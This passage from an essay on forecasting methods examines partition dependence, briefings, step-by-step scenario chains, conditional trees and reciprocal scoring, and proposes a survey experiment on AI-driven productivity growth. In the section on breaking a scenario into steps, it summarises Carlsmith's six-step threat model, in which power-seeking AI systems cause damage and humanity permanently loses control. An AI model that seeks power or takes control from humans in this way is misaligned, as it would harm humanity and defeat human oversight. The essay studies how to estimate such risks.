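Organisers can list the alternatives themselves instead of prompting respondents to think of them. Respondents then divide 100% among a complete list of outcomes, so their estimates can't add up to 164%, as the physicians' did. But the organisers have to choose how many outcomes to list, and that choice changes the answers (partition dependence).

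Suppose an expert believes there is a 10% chance of AI-driven growth above 3% a year, but gives a weight of 0.2 to an equal split among the options offered. The expert would answer a yes-or-no question with 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. If the expert instead divides 100% among four ranges, one of which is growth above 3%, the answer for that range is 8% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%. If the organisers split growth above 3% into three ranges, making six in all, the answers for those three add up to 8% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%, the same as for the yes-or-no question. Adding more ranges above 3% could push the total higher still.

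Organisers can measure the weight, w, that experts put on splitting probability equally among the listed outcomes by giving random halves of a panel different lists. If one half gives a scenario 14% in a two-outcome list and the other gives it 8% in a five-outcome list, then 0.5w − 0.2w must equal 6 points, so w is 0.2. The underlying belief is then (14% − 10%) / 0.8 = 5%. The calculation is valid only if w is the same for both halves and the longer list doesn't bring new reasons to mind. Under support theory, a longer list does bring new reasons to mind, so the corrected figure is only a rough guide.

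Scales without categories can have a similar effect. Dellavigna, Otis and Vivalt randomly varied how people forecast the results of three studies in development economics (*Forecasting the Results of Experiments*). Most changes to the format made little difference, but sliders with a wider range led to higher forecasts. A slider for economic growth that ends at 30% might therefore get higher answers than one that ends at 10%, even from the same forecasters.

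### Briefings and workshops

Technical experts may know little about the obstacles to a technology because these lie outside their field. Researchers who study technology forecasts have proposed combining technical specialists' judgments with those of people who know about adoption and public policy. In a pilot study, forecasters briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help.

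Wider ranges are desirable where experts have been overconfident, and reviews of past technology forecasts often find that the real values fall outside the predicted ranges. But the pilot's result is about the width of the ranges and doesn't show that accuracy improved. Proper scoring rules penalise both ranges that miss the real value and ranges that are needlessly wide, so a comparison over many technologies using these rules could show whether accuracy improved.

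Discussion among experts can widen ranges too. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts* describes a workshop on risks to New Zealand's bays, after which experts agreed more with one another but gave wider ranges. The workshop had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice.

For an AI panel, a briefing would have a clear advantage over asking experts to list obstacles, because it can supply facts they didn't know. But it would also give the organisers more influence over the forecasts. A briefing that covered only regulation and energy shortages would lower forecasts, much as a vivid scenario might raise them.

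### Breaking a scenario into steps

Another way to bring obstacles to mind is to make the forecaster judge each stage of a scenario separately. The best-known example in AI comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gives each of six steps a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

| By 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps |
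|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands the value of power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in harmful ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
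| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six premises gives about 5%. Superforecasters later rated the same premises and arrived at a lower overall figure. By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

Estimating each step separately shows where people disagree, which a single number can't do. It also makes forecasters consider how the scenario could fail at each step, which counteracts the tendency to overestimate long chains of events. But small changes to each step greatly change the final estimate. With six steps, a product of 5% corresponds to an average of about 61% per step (the sixth root of 0.05), and a product of 10% to about 68%. Adding seven points to each step therefore doubles the estimate, and few people can tell a 61% chance from a 68%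 chance.

Critics argue that long chains of steps push estimates too low. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year.

Several errors could produce such a result. People may forget to update their estimates as they go along. A candidate who has survived four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the fifth should be higher. Suppose two steps in an AI forecast each have a 50% chance when judged alone, but the second has a 90% chance if the first has happened. The chance of both is 45%, but someone who multiplies the separate figures gets 25%. People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have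 a 99% chance and a cautious forecaster gives each one 90%, the product falls from 90% to 35%.

A chain also leaves out other routes to the same outcome. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that people, including medical professionals, overlook alternative causes when they reason from a cause to its effect, but not when they reason from an effect to its cause. Forecasters have to reason from cause to effect at each step in Carlsmith's argument. When judging whether humanity would lose power after some systems misbehave, a forecaster may think only of those systems and forget that humans might hand over control for other reasons, which would make the estimate for that step too low.

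The main reply is that these are errors in using the method, which careful forecasters can avoid. Carlsmith states every premise as conditional on the ones before it, and includes an appendix on the problems that arguments with many steps can cause. His 5% covers only scenarios in which all six premises are true, not the total risk from AI, so another route to catastrophe would raise the total without making the 5% wrong. The fallacy also doesn't apply to every long chain, because a scenario that really does need six uncertain things to happen is improbable.

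A forecaster can test how much the answer depends on the number of steps by merging some of them. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth steps have a joint probability of 65% × 40% = 26%. Someone who judged them together, as "AI systems end up taking power from humanity", might say 40%, which would raise the overall estimate from 5% to 8%. At least one of the answers would have to be wrong, but the forecaster wouldn't know whether judging the steps separately had made the estimate too low or judging them together had led them to overlook a way the scenario could fail.

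### Tools for long-range risks

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposed tools for forecasts that nobody can check for decades. Karger and Tetlock helped to run the XPT shortly afterwards. The simplest tool is a question cluster, a group of short-range questions about early signs of a long-range outcome. The paper's example is rapid AI progress that disrupts office jobs by about 2040, for which experts chose three early signs in 2015. Each sign should be closely related to the outcome but only weakly related to the others, so that each adds information.

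Clusters of signs let forecasters check some of their forecasts soon, but they widen attention only if some of the signs would count against the scenario. A list of software skills that AI might acquire by 2028 keeps forecasters thinking about capability, whereas asking whether large firms will still be hiring as many junior accountants would test whether capability is changing employment.

A conditional tree arranges such questions in order and asks for a forecast on every branch. In an example with invented probabilities, Karger and colleagues first ask whether AI will score more than 70% on a software engineering test by 2030, which the forecasters think is 50% likely. They then ask whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045.

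| Software test by 2030 | Growth above 15% by 2045 | Catastrophe by 2070 if growth is above 15% | Catastrophe by 2070 if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 70% | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| Below 70% | 10% | 5% | 1% |

If AI passes the test, the chance of catastrophe is 0.45 × 20% + 0.55 × 8% = 13.4%. If it fails, the chance is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%. Before the result is known, the forecast is 7.4%, halfway between the two. Unlike Carlsmith's chain, the tree also requires a probability of catastrophe for the cases where a step doesn't happen, so the forecast includes those routes.

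Karger and colleagues choose among possible questions using an "evidence ratio". This is the difference between the average forecasts on the two branches, divided by how much forecasters disagree within each branch (plus a small constant that prevents division by zero). If the standard deviations in the example were 8 points and 4 points, the ratio would be about 12 / 6 = 2. It would be close to zero for a question unrelated to AI, such as whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series.

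A high ratio means forecasters agree that a question matters, but they could all be wrong. For example, a panel that had spent years thinking about capability would give high ratios to questions about capability. High-ratio questions also seem hard to find. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, even the best short-range questions closed little of the gap between the two sides. Organisers should also ask for the probability of the first event before anyone sees the branches, because assuming an event can make it seem more likely.

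In reciprocal scoring, forecasters split into two teams, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to be careful and well informed, the best way to predict its median is to work out the right answer. The organisers can score everyone within days, even on a question about 2100. Karger and colleagues hope this will encourage people to think as carefully about distant outcomes as about ones they will live to see.

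*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) compared ways of rewarding 1,284 people for forecasting ten quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy against the real outcome, another competed to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third received prizes at random. The median error scores, where lower is better, were −0.53 for the group judged on outcomes, −0.52 for the group judged against the panel and −0.34 for the group given random prizes. On a measure that took account of each person's whole range, the group judged on outcomes did slightly better than the group judged against the panel (p = 0.03).

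Predicting a panel is therefore a good substitute for predicting the world when the panel is good and the question is short-range. Neither condition is guaranteed for AI catastrophes. Karger and colleagues note that the method can also fail if people expect the other team to be biased, ignore information that the other team lacks, make little effort, or collude. They suggest using large teams to reduce the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams won't help when an AI researcher knows about an unreleased model and isn't allowed to tell anyone.

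Reciprocal scoring also doesn't protect against an error that both teams share. Suppose the wording of an extinction question raises the other team's median from 2% to 4%. A forecaster who isn't swayed by the wording and believes 2% will score better by answering 4%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions. The method rewards effort, but it would have to be combined with different question wordings to reveal inflation.

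### A four-arm experiment on one AI question

Most of these methods have been tested with students or on topics other than AI, but a survey could compare several of them directly. For example, it could ask how likely it is that American output per hour worked will grow by at least 3% a year, on average, from 2027 to 2031. All respondents would first read a sentence saying that AI could let each worker produce much more, and then each would get one of four versions of the question at random.

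| Version | What respondents do | What could distort the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario alone | Type a percentage | Focalism, and a pull towards 50% |
| Scenario plus countervailing factors | Read about slow adoption, regulation, power shortages and AI errors that people have to check, then type a percentage | The list is one-sided and may suggest what the organisers believe |
| Full answer set | Divide 100% among growth below 1%, 1–2%, 2–3%, and 3% or more | A pull towards 25% |
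| Reference class first | See growth in each past five-year period, work out how often it reached 3%, then type a percentage | The past may be a poor guide to AI |

Some respondents may not know the facts in the briefing or the historical figures, so the organisers should also ask whether they already knew them. If estimates fall as much among economists who knew the figures as among those who didn't, the prompt worked by directing attention rather than by giving new information.

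Researchers should compare the answers as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), because a rise from 2% to 3% is important and barely changes an average of percentages. A 1.5-fold increase in the odds would turn an answer of 20% into 27%, or an answer of 5% into 7.3%. On the log scale, the size of this change (δ) is ln 1.5, or about 0.405. The number of people needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ² ≈ 15.7 σ² / δ²

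where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. Taking σ as 1.5, which is an assumption, n is 15.7 × 2.25 / 0.164, or about 215. In a group centred on 20%, that spread would put about two-thirds of the answers between 5% and 53%.

Four arms then need about 860 experts. LEAP has 339, which is too few, while the 2,778 people who answered ESPAI in 2023 would be more than enough. A two-arm experiment with all of LEAP's experts could detect a change in the odds of about 1.6-fold or more, which would be enough to find a large effect of countervailing factors. The required sample size is sensitive to the assumed spread. If σ is 2, each arm needs about 380 people and the whole experiment about 1,530. Comparing three versions with the scenario alone also raises the risk of at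 least one false positive, and a standard correction for this increases the requirement from 215 to about 290 per arm.

Answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, so the researchers would have to decide in advance how to treat them, for example by counting 0% as 0.1%. That choice could change the result if many people answered 0%, so the researchers should repeat the analysis with other values.

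Suppose the averages, converted back to percentages, are 20% for the scenario alone, 14% with countervailing factors, 18% for the full answer set and 10% after the reference class. The odds for the scenario alone are 1.5 times the odds with countervailing factors and 2.25 times the odds after the reference class. The experiment would probably detect both of these differences but miss the smaller one between the scenario alone and the full answer set. An expert who believes the probability is 15% but gives a weight of 0.1 to equal shares for every answer would report 18.5% for the scenario alone and 16% for the full answer set, so a null result for that comparison would not rule out some partition dependence.

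The organisers could test which version is best calibrated by adding thirty questions that resolve within a year, on topics such as benchmark scores, hiring and company spending on AI. Each expert would get the same version throughout, because an expert who switched might remember the obstacles from an earlier question, and the groups would no longer be distinct.
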